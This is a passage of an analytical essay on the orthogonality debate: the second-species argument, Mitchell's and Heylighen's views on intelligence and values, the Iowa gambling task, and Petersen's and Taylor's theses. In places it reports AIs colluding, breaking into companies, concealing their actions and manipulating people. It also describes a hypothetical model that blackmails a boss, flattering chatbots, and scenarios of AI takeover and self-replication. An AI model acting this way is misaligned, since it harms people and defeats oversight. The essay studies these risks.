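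Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an evolutionary sense, to describe behavior that spreads AIs at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and genes for killing cubs spread even though no lion intends to spread them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, says that an AI that puts people out of work has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is. This definition lets Hendrycks avoid guessing what an AI would want, but it also means that a selfish AI need not have anything we would ordinarily call interests, since a power loom that put weavers out of work would count as selfish too. He considers the danger especially serious if AIs come to act selfishly on purpose, because they could then plan against our attempts to stop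 them.

Hendrycks calls his account of how this might happen speculative and far from certain. He thinks people could weaken the pressure by carefully designing AIs' motives, limiting what the AIs can do, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation. Unprecedented global coordination might even prevent the competition the argument depends on.

### The comparison in 2026

People who work on AI safety still use the comparison. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 and joined METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In September he told the BBC that AI is in some ways better seen as a second species, which we are practically bringing to life, than as a technology. According to Лаврентьева's *ИИ может стать новым видом, который человек не сможет контролировать* (2026), a Russian report on the interview, Engels said that such a species could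 have many ways to gradually take away humanity's influence over its own future. He wants people to decide in advance how they will keep control of systems much more intelligent than humans.

IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese report on Engels's resignation, says that recent incidents had added to the worries he drew from the comparison with gorillas. AIs had colluded with one another, broken into companies, concealed what they were doing and manipulated people. He was troubled less by the damage from any one incident than by the doubt they all cast on the reliability of increasingly independent systems. He was especially concerned about AIs helping to build more capable AIs before anyone knows how to make that process safe.

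These incidents make it harder to describe AI as an ordinary technology, since a bridge can't hide its cracks from an inspector. They are less clearly evidence that AI is a second species. An AI might break into a company to complete a task somebody gave it, ignoring everything else. That would be dangerous, but the AI might have no aims left once the task was over.

In one version of the animal comparison, humans survive but still lose the contest with AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) covered a warning from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that AIs could reshape the world without human control and keep people as a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo.

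### Four assumptions about rivalry

To get from separability to a rival species, one has to make some assumptions about how many minds there will be, what they will want and how they will get it:

1. A unified group: AIs will act as one side, with humans on the other.
2. Interests of its own: this group will have lasting aims that people did not give it, and it will pursue them even when people object.
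3. Competition for the same goods: AIs and humans will want things that they cannot both have, such as land, energy or control of the future.
4. A contest decided by intelligence: the more intelligent side will win.

Ngo gives the first assumption some support. He told AXRP that developers will probably make many copies of any successful AI, and that if the original is misaligned, the copies will be too. But copies with the same goal would be rivals if each wanted to be in charge. Hendrycks's argument depends on AIs competing with each other, and he warns that this could lead to perpetual conflict among them. AIs that fight each other could still displace us, since humans displaced other animals while fighting each other. The comparison may therefore not need the first assumption, as long as no powerful AI takes our side.

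The word "species" makes the second assumption seem more natural than it is. Every living species descends from ancestors that survived and reproduced, so we expect its members to look after themselves. An AI has no such ancestry unless something like Hendrycks's selection process supplies it. Ngo concedes that his arguments about AIs' goals may rely too heavily on treating them like people. He doesn't see how to avoid this entirely, because humans are the best example we have of general intelligence. He also says that humans would not have succeeded through intelligence alone, without their "relentless drive to survive and thrive." If AIs lacked that drive, our history would be a poor guide to what they would do. Of his premises, Ngo is least confident that AIs will be agents with large-scale goals.

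Whether the third assumption is true depends on what the two sides want. Only one species can be dominant, so conflict is guaranteed in Altman's example. But two parties can divide or trade energy and computing power. The usual argument for expecting competition over these anyway is instrumental convergence, since an agent with large enough goals might always have a use for more of either.

Hendrycks bases the fourth assumption partly on speed. Computer processors operate at least a million times faster than human nerve cells. If an AI could think a million times faster than we do, each second a person spent considering a reply would give it more than eleven days to think. AIs could also work together in far larger groups than people can. Ngo is more cautious, since his fourth premise allows that restrictions on AIs and cooperation among humans could change the outcome. Critics of the animal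 comparison also doubt that individual intelligence put humans in charge, and AI Impacts mentions shared culture as another explanation.

Joe Carlsmith considers the second species argument the most succinct case for worrying about AI. When he has only two sentences to explain the risk, he often says something like "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." But he also describes the argument as "very far from airtight logic" and calls it an intuition pump, an example that prompts a reaction without proving anything. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he likewise treats the idea that creating agents much more intelligent than us is "playing with fire" as background to his six premises.

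Ngo defends taking the argument seriously with an analogy he credits to Russell. If we received a message from space that aliens would land on Earth sometime in the next century, we might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens would be hostile, but we should still put a great deal of effort into preparing for them. Ngo warns against pushing this too far, for example by saying that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1 percent. He says that most safety researchers think the chance is much higher, and that if it really is so low, their concepts and arguments are probably confused and need sorting out first.

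## The view that intelligence depends on emotions and values

Ngo's argument works only if machines can become more capable than people without coming to share their goals. Melanie Mitchell and Francis Heylighen both think this assumption is based on a mistake about what intelligence is. Mitchell argues from the human brain and body, and Heylighen from evolution and the number of possibilities any thinker has to ignore.

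### Mitchell's case against pure intelligence

Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by getting rid of all the people. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a 2019 newspaper essay, Mitchell objects that no machine could have this combination of traits. It is supposed to be better than any human at "general wisdom and social skills" and to keep a computer's speed and precision, yet it lacks the common sense to see what is wrong with its plan. She holds that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would temper whatever the machine was trying to do.

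In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to expect too much too soon. The last is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She challenges it with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures behind thought are richly connected to those that handle sensation and movement. Linguists have pointed out how often people use physical metaphors for abstract things, such as grasping an idea or feeling close to a friend. Mitchell adds that emotions and "irrational" biases may be part of what makes clear thinking possible, though people usually regard them as obstacles to it. She concludes that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests "pure rationality" could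 exist apart from the rest of it.

She borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not." He reasoned that your neurons do complex calculations all the time, but you can't use them directly to add up your grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to the fast arithmetic in its own circuits. Hofstadter was half right. Language models often make mistakes when they do long sums in words, but they can also get the computer's speed by writing and running a short program, much as a person can use a calculator.

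In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell doubts that anyone could insert goals into a machine from outside. She thinks it much more likely that the machine would develop them through "its own social and cultural upbringing," as we do.

The evidence for this view is weaker than it sounds, because psychologists and neuroscientists study humans and other animals, in which intelligence and goals evolved together. They would find the two connected whether or not an engineer could separate them, so it isn't surprising that nothing in their work supports a pure intelligence. Mitchell acknowledges in the 2019 essay that she "can't prove" her belief that general intelligence requires our apparent shortcomings, and in 2021 she lists as an open question how far the parts of human cognition can be separated.

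Her conclusion is also less reassuring than she suggests. If nobody can simply insert goals into an intelligent machine, then nobody can simply insert good ones. Many people with a full social upbringing, common sense and a strong sense of self have become tyrants. An AI that acquired its goals in human society might acquire those of a tyrant such as Francis I.

### Patients who reason well and choose badly

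The best-known human evidence that good judgment needs emotion comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients who had been intelligent, creative and successful before the damage. Afterwards they still had normal IQ scores, memory, language and logic, but they had trouble planning a day's work or choosing suitable friends, and they lost money, reputation and family through their decisions. They also showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them.

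Damasio suspected that the loss of emotion explained the bad decisions. He proposed that this part of the brain stores links between kinds of situation and the feelings that accompanied them in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the link reactivates the bodily state that belongs to the feeling, such as a tightening of the stomach, or the brain's representation of that state. This serves as a warning against one of the options or an encouragement to choose it. Damasio calls it a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. The person may not notice the marker, but it quickly rules out some options and leaves few enough to reason about. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and prone to error.

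For years nobody could measure the problem in a laboratory, because the patients passed the tests. One patient, E.V.R., had a perfect score on a standard test of flexible thinking and solved hypothetical social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as anyone else. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game to measure the problem, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Each player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to make as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the pattern, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

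| Deck | Win per card | Wins over 10 cards | Penalties over 10 cards | Net over 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, frequent and smaller | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, rare and large | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250, frequent and smaller | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250, rare and large | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who took only from C and D would gain $2,500.

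Forty-four healthy people played, along with seven patients who had ventromedial damage, including E.V.R., and nine who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried every deck, favored A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. The patients with damage elsewhere did about as well, though several had memory problems. The ventromedial patients kept going back to A and B. When the researchers repeated the game over the following months, the healthy players improved but E.V.R. didn't.

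A later experiment seemed to link the patients' choices to emotion. Healthy players sweat very slightly before they take a card from a risky deck, which raises the electrical conductance of their skin. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, reported that the patients showed no such response before choosing. In 1997 the same group claimed that healthy players start making good choices before they consciously know which decks are good, and concluded that the bodily signal must be guiding them.

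### What the card game really measures

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had known so little. The Iowa group had stopped the game from time to time to ask open questions, such as what the player knew about what was going on. People often leave things out when they answer such questions, especially things they're not yet sure of. Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. The students given the questionnaire nearly always knew enough to explain their good choices. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, so there was no need to suppose that an unconscious feeling had been guiding them.

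They also suggested that the patients did badly because the task requires players to learn to like a losing deck and then learn to avoid it. One of the losing decks pays $100 nine times before the first penalty, so a player who tries it is $900 ahead before losing $1,250. Other experiments had shown that patients with this kind of damage have difficulty when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, concluded that this difficulty largely explains the patients' results. When they changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

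Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory had never depended on the players' ignorance. Some of the patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose them, and these patients also showed no skin response. They argued that these patients lacked the signal that turns knowledge into action, and that people also need such a signal to give up a choice that has stopped paying. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a part of the brain that helps select actions, so the signal need not go through the body. They argued that no existing result required somatic markers, but did not claim to have disproved them. In a critical review, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence also judged that the theory needs more support to remain tenable.

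Maia and McClelland have the stronger argument about the game, mainly because of the shuffled decks. If the patients had lost a general ability to feel that an option is bad, changing the order of the cards should not have returned their play to normal. But Maia and McClelland tested students, and those results can't explain why E.V.R. ruined his life. Both sides also agree that a person can know which choice is better and still not make it.

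E.V.R. could say what one ought to do in a moral dilemma about as well as other people. This is some evidence that a person can understand morality without being motivated to act on it, so the case can also be used to argue that intelligence is separable from values.

A program with no body could do well at the card game. Suppose it takes ten cards from each deck and works out the average result per card, which is −$25 for A and B and +$25 for C and D. It has broken even at that point, and if it takes its remaining 60 cards from C and D, it should finish about $1,500 ahead. To do this, it needs a preference for more money over less and a running estimate of what each deck is worth. Those estimates do a small part of the ranking of options that emotion does, without any bodily sensation.

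The program's task is easy because someone else has already reduced the world to four decks of cards and assigned a payoff to every card. E.V.R. did badly even at that task, and in ordinary life he also had to notice for himself what mattered. The patients' cases may well show that practical intelligence needs some way of picking out what matters, but they don't show that it has to be a feeling.

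### Some emotion or kind emotion

Mitchell's view is reassuring about AI only if the emotions that intelligence needs include some concern for others. A fear of losing money would be enough to keep a gambler away from decks A and B. Emotions also don't always improve decisions. Bechara and colleagues note in their 2005 reply that in certain tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

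Psychopathy is a more direct test, since people with strong psychopathic traits tend to be callous and feel little guilt or empathy. If kindness were part of intelligence, they should score much lower on intelligence tests. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole, which means that differences in one account for about half of one percent of the differences in the other. An earlier meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) covered psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. It found no general support for the idea that people with these traits are unusually intelligent, or for the idea that they are compensating for low intelligence.

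This counts strongly against any close tie between kindness and what the tests measure. But Damasio's patients also scored normally on IQ tests, so the tests don't measure everything people need to run their lives. Some people with psychopathic traits are reckless and do themselves great harm, and a defender of Mitchell could say that they lack part of general intelligence in her broader sense. People with psychopathic traits also have emotions, such as anger and boredom, and they want money, status and excitement. They are therefore a poor model for a machine that feels nothing, but a fairly good one for a mind with strong wants, adequate common sense and little concern for others. For intelligence to make a superintelligence safe, it would have to bring concern for others with it.

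### Where Heylighen thinks values come from

For Heylighen, the important connection is between intelligence and values. His argument doesn't require a machine to feel anything. He thinks language models are already remarkably intelligent and have no feelings.

Heylighen begins with what living things have to do to stay alive. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, taking in food and getting rid of waste, and if it stops, it dies. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to drink, whereas a river that is drying up does nothing to find more water. Heylighen regards autopoiesis as the origin of value, since whatever keeps the process going is good for the organism and whatever threatens it is bad.

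Organisms have evolved internal tests that reject a bad action before it can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling these tests vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. Evolution has accumulated an enormous number of them, from the membrane of a cell to a person's sense of fairness. They often conflict, and no single formula combines them. Heylighen thinks this makes organisms more adaptable, because one selector can keep another in check.

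A language model has no such history. Its makers and users have selected it for usefulness, not for an ability to survive on its own. If the power fails in a data center, the model stops, and the staff try to get it running again. Heylighen therefore sees no reason why it should want to dominate anyone. Animals developed that desire through rivalry over food and mates, and a system doesn't acquire it by being able to reason like a human. He expects the opposite fault, a slavish eagerness to please, which has already led chatbots to encourage people in their delusions.

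The model still picks up values from human writing, as preferences about which words come next. Given the words "Killing innocent people is," it will very probably continue with "morally wrong" or something similar, because people who write those words tend to continue that way. Heylighen thinks that the model acquires knowledge and values together in this way and that nobody could neatly separate them afterwards.

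### An impossible search

He also argues that separating intelligence from emotions and values would make any mind helpless. In AI research, the frame problem is the difficulty of deciding what to take into account when almost anything could matter. An agent that tried to examine every possibility before acting would never act.

Heylighen gives the example of an answer 500 words long, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000 choices for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on. Since 10,000 is 10⁴, the number of possible answers is

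10,000⁵⁰⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

or a one followed by two thousand zeros. Most of them are gibberish, but an agent that had to score every answer would have to look at the gibberish too. Suppose that each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had been checking a trillion answers a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago. Together they would have checked about 4 × 10¹⁰⁹ by now, which is nowhere near enough. Faster computers won't solve this.

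According to Heylighen, people avoid the problem because their values direct their attention to what is relevant, and language models avoid it because they have learned what people find relevant. A machine with one fixed goal would lack that guidance. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, computer viruses, nesting birds and every human being, along with all the ways of dealing with each and how those remedies interact. Metal beams, for example, keep out termites but rust, while concrete doesn't rust but can rot. He concludes that such a machine could never make enough progress to threaten humanity.

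### Why the search does not need human values

Heylighen is right that nothing could search 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers one by one, but a language model doesn't have to, because it chooses one word at a time. With his figures, it scores 10,000 candidates 500 times, and a computer can easily compute those five million scores. The model may not find the best possible answer, but it can find a very good one if the score for each next word is a reliable guide.

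The scores need to be reliable, but they don't have to express human values. Heylighen's other example, chess, shows this. He reckons that a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No machine could check them all, but chess programs beat the best humans by looking only some way ahead and scoring the positions they reach. In Go, machines can even learn to do this scoring without human guidance. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. It learned which moves to examine, with winning as its only goal.

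Heylighen can reply that board games have fixed rules and a clear result, and that rules of thumb from one field seldom work in another. So far, human writing has been the main source of a sense of relevance broad enough for ordinary life, which is a good reason to expect machines built from it to know a great deal about what people value. But a swindler needs this knowledge too. Someone who knows that a widow is lonely and trusts her bank can use that to rob her as well as to help her. Heylighen's argument shows that a capable agent must know what people value, but he treats this knowledge as though it were the same as sharing those values.

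The argument about obstacles also overstates what the paperclip maker would need to do. A company that wants to make money deals with the likely problems and handles others as they come up, without first listing everything that could go wrong. It may do very well this way, sometimes at other people's expense. A machine could pursue a single final goal in the same way, using many learned rules of thumb to decide what to look at next. Its plan would not be perfect, but it could still do serious harm.

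Heylighen also claims that plausible text is decent text. He says that the writing on which models are trained is very unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels, histories, court records and internet forums are full of them. His unfinished sentence about killing innocent people has an obvious moral ending. In a thriller where a poisoner is about to explain a scheme to an accomplice, however, the most plausible continuation is the scheme. He also says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory has zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material, except perhaps because it was trained on commentaries on Bostrom's example. But models are trained on those commentaries, and no doubt on a good deal of other fiction and speculation about machines that turn on people.

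Heylighen recognizes that models need further training to refuse harmful requests, and that people sometimes get around it. He also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. This example is hard to reconcile with his view that learned values filter out harmful steps, because the model is trained on human writing and still chooses a harmful means to a harmless end. If better training can prevent this, as he would say, then the safety comes from the training and not from the nature of intelligence. Experiments on trained models can measure how far a model's values follow from its abilities.

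Heylighen limits his reassurance to systems that depend on people. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favor those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might then evolve a drive of their own and compete with humans for electricity. He fears something like a computer virus with the intelligence to adapt, and advises against giving agents the power to replicate. Hendrycks largely agrees, but thinks competition between companies could start the process without any AI copying itself.

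### Mathematics without a body

Mitchell's claim that thought depends on a body has since faced a hard test. If abstract ideas grow out of physical experience, a system that has never had a body should handle the most abstract ideas poorly.

Yet Heylighen, who is not enthusiastic about superintelligence, grants that AI has recently achieved impressive results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. A conjecture is a proposed statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, so a system that settles one can't have copied the answer from a textbook.

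These results show that a system can do original work in an abstract science without a body, hunger or a childhood. They also count against the broader intuition behind Mitchell's 2019 forecast that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries."

Mitchell has two possible defenses. One is that mathematics suits computers particularly well. In 2021 she pointed out that difficult mathematics has often been easier for machines than walking down a crowded sidewalk, and Heylighen likewise puts theorem proving among the well-structured problems where computing power helps most. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but nobody can check a friendship or a foreign policy that way, so how well AI does at open-ended work is a separate question. The other defense is that the models learned mathematics from people who had bodies, so the textbooks already contained whatever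 physical experience contributes to the subject. That may be true, but it would mean that a machine can get the benefits of having a body from written records, and that lacking one does not limit its intelligence in the way Mitchell supposed.

Mathematics is a weaker objection to Heylighen's position, because he never thought that intelligence required feelings. A system looking for a proof can't try every sequence of symbols, so it must prefer some approaches to others, and in a broad sense those preferences are values. Mathematicians have them too, and call them taste. They help decide which lemma to try next, and have nothing to do with whether anybody gets hurt.

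## The view that greater intelligence changes what a mind wants

A mind might start out caring about nobody and come to care about others as it grew more intelligent. People who expect intelligence to change a mind's goals can accept most of what Bostrom says about possible minds, because their claim is about what happens to goals when a mind learns and reflects. Some of them think reasoning leads toward what is good. Others think it leads away from simple goals like making paperclips, but not toward human values.

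### What people assume about clever machines

People seem to find the hopeful version of this view natural. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In three of the studies, they separated moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong and why, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others, and told participants to understand intelligence much as Bostrom does.

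In one study, 353 British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence was either extremely high or very low. They rated the intelligent version higher on both moral competence and moral motivation. Setting aside the effects of the other factors, intelligence accounted for about 50 percent of the variation in competence ratings and 16 percent in motivation ratings. Another 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a scientific breakthrough that raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman. They rated moral motivation higher after the breakthrough, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Asked directly what such a breakthrough would change, 365 more people expected OmegaAI to become more motivated to act morally (0.92) and more trustworthy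 (0.78), but also more dangerous (0.46).

These results are evidence about people. OmegaAI doesn't exist, so opinions about it can't show what a real machine would want, and Myers and Everett say the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. The participants may have been applying their beliefs about humans, but that would not easily explain why the breakthrough changed their judgments of OmegaAI more than their judgments of Tom.

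Their expectation could still do harm. Myers and Everett note that more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral judgments, but attribute this largely to developers' safety work. People who credit intelligence instead may see less need for that work.

### Finding out what is good

Philosophers have better arguments for the same expectation. Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths the way it discovers mathematical ones. An AI that could take over the world would have to reason well about nearly everything, and it would be odd if ethics were the one subject it couldn't master.

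Kantians argue from consistency instead. Myers and Everett describe a version from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, in which any agent needs certain things, such as freedom, to act at all. It must therefore claim a right to them, and it would contradict itself if it denied the same right to other agents. On this view, an AI that violated people's rights would be making a logical mistake.

An agent can want its freedom without claiming a right to it, which is a problem for the Kantian argument. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible and is perfectly consistent about it. He would fight anyone who tried to stop him, but he needn't think they were wronging him.

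The usual reply to moral realists, which comes from Hume, is that learning what is good need not make a mind want it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against. They need not steer the world to the same place, even if both are extremely good at steering. Learning a moral fact could therefore improve an AI's predictions without changing its aims.

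Many realists answer that anyone who really sees that an act is wrong has seen a reason not to do it, and that a rational mind responds to reasons. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays helps the realist. If the man thought clearly about why Tuesdays should be different, he might begin to care about pain on those days, even if he had never wanted to be more reasonable. On this view, clear thinking would also remove the kind of desire Bostrom uses to defend his thesis, one strong enough to override morality. Humans often fail to do what they know is right, but a realist can blame this on temptation or weakness of will, which a superintelligence might not have.

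This answer relies on a more demanding idea of rationality than Bostrom's idea of intelligence. If there are moral reasons, a mind that responded to every good reason would be moral by definition. But developers train AIs to complete tasks, so the realist has to show that an AI that gets better at prediction and planning will also respond better to moral reasons. Human history offers some support, since people have reasoned their way out of prejudices that once seemed obviously true. But those people already had some sympathy for others. Also, if two people start with different views, reasoning can make each person's views more consistent without bringing them closer to agreement.

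### Petersen on goals that an AI has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues for the hopeful conclusion mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts. He begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. It is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometers long, or paperclips that nobody could use because all the paper and all the people have been turned into paperclips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is.

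However, learning seems to require a standard. If the AI corrects its goal to fit a deeper one, the deeper one was its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means making all of one's aims and beliefs fit together while leaving every one open to revision. He thinks coherence is enough to guide an AI's reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value good cheer over money.

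A coherent agent also has to be able to count on its future self to share its goals. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman called Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen says Hortense looks less like one agent than like two agents at war.

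A program can copy itself or change almost everything about itself, so its future self is hard to distinguish from a descendant. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes we might identify such beings by a continuing thread of goals instead of by their bodies or memories. Petersen extends this thread into the past, arguing that an AI that aims its successors at its own goals must recognize that its human designers aimed it at theirs. An AI built to make paperclips would therefore ask why its designers wanted them, and would make useful ones. If its designer wanted them only for revenge, the AI would recognize that other people had shaped the designer's goals too, and would end up considering everyone's. Petersen thinks that trying to make everyone's goals cohere is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

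The weakest step in the argument is the one from an agent's successors to its predecessors. An agent cares what its successors want because it relies on them to carry out its plans, but it doesn't rely on its predecessors for that. Grown children often know what their parents hoped for and do something else, and we don't call them incoherent. An AI might also decide what counts as a paperclip by following the inclinations its training left it with, without consulting anyone.

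Petersen makes an exception for goals so simple that an AI would not need to learn them, such as making as many objects as possible with one exact alloy, shape and size. He says we would still be in serious trouble if such a goal could drive a superintelligence. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent.

### Values that shift without meeting

In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis. She thinks that a mind's values tend to change as its intelligence increases, but that different minds can still end up with different values. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the idea that all minds end up with the same goals if they become intelligent enough.

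Taylor argues that real agents don't divide neatly, as is usually assumed, into beliefs that improve with learning and values that stay the same. One reason is that we express our values in terms of what we think the world contains. Someone might want to go on existing and assume that this means keeping the same atoms. If she learns that physics doesn't distinguish between atoms of the same kind, she has to decide what she wanted to preserve, and her old value may not settle the question. A paperclip maximizer could have the same difficulty if its understanding of physics became so advanced that "paperclip" no longer referred to anything definite.

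Taylor's most technical example is logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, so no proof will ever correct their probabilities. In that respect they resemble values. Yet the longer the procedure runs, the more it adjusts these probabilities to fit its others, though they need not approach any one correct answer. Taylor thinks that much of what we call values may behave like this when a mind reflects.

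She also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Imagine two people deciding whether to take an umbrella:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain, in their opinion | 25% | 50% |
| How bad it is to get wet | 12 | 6 |
| How bad it is to carry an umbrella on a dry day | 2 | 3 |
| Expected cost of leaving it at home | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost of taking it | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both of them take the umbrella, and we could not tell from this choice that they disagree about anything. In general, if P(w) is the probability of a state of the world w and U(a, w) is the value of doing a in that state, then

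Σ P(w) · U(a, w) = Σ [k(w) · P(w)] · [U(a, w) / k(w)]

for any positive k(w). As long as the new probabilities add up to one, they describe an agent with different beliefs and different values that makes the same choices. To turn Anna into Ben, k is 2 for rain and ⅔ for dry weather.

Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, and the example shows why. Suppose weather records convince Ben that the chance of rain is only 25 percent. The expected cost of leaving his umbrella at home falls to 1.5 and the cost of taking it rises to 2.25, so he leaves it behind while Anna still takes hers. His behavior changed because he learned something, but he minds getting wet as much as before. The argument shows that we can't always infer an agent's values from its behavior, which is a serious problem for anyone testing an AI, but it doesn't show that the agent has no fixed values.

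It does affect Yudkowsky's story about the aliens who pay for paperclips, because there a belief about payment takes the place of a desire for paperclips. People would revise that belief as they learned more about the aliens and what they counted as a paperclip. Taylor thinks this makes the story a poor model of a goal that intelligence does not change.

None of this rules out building an agent whose goal sits in a separate formula. But many systems trained by reinforcement learning don't keep goals and planning apart, because combining them saves effort, as *Orthogonality is expensive* describes.

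### Learning to win at Minecraft

Taylor has since offered a simpler example, an AI learning to play the video game Minecraft. *From diamond mining to open world survival* explains that a player can roam, gather resources, make tools, fight and build in a single session. Beating the game means killing a dragon, which takes a lot of preparation. Rewarding an AI for beating the game is a poor way to train it to do so.

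Suppose winning a game takes ten steps in a row, and an AI that starts out acting at random has a 1 percent chance of managing each. It would win about once in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, games. If it got a reward only for winning, it would almost certainly never get one, so it would have nothing to learn from. Now suppose it also gets a reward for each step, and one reward is enough to teach it that step for good. It would need about 100 games to learn each step, and about 1,000 to learn all ten. Real AIs don't learn a step from a single success, but they face the same problem.

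Developers therefore also reward the AI for things that help it win, such as exploring and collecting resources. This makes it a better player, but it has not been trained only to win. If it comes to value what it was rewarded for, it may keep digging for diamonds when it could be fighting the dragon. Taylor concludes that, for a given way of building minds, some goals produce more capable agents than others. Evolution may be another case, since it gave people hunger, lust and love for their children rather than a direct desire to leave as many descendants as possible.

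The example is good evidence against strong orthogonality for agents that learn by trial and error, but it doesn't show that a capable player must keep valuing exploration. Developers could phase out the extra rewards once the player won regularly, and an AI that already understood the game could work out for itself that it needed a sword.

In *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, Taylor suggests calling an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy. By this standard, a very impatient agent is less intelligent because it doesn't stop to build up resources. Other goals might make an agent more intelligent. Taylor imagines agents that all believe Newton's physics is the whole truth. The ones that enjoy building varied and interesting things are more likely to stumble on a quantum computer, which Newton's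 physics can't explain. But these conclusions follow partly from the definition. If we measure an agent's intelligence by the means to power it acquires, agents whose goals lead them to acquire those means will look more intelligent.

### Competition and the love of intelligence

In the April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, Taylor follows the philosopher Nick Land in arguing that competition pushes minds toward wanting more intelligence for its own sake. Taylor doesn't claim that all minds will end up with the same goals.

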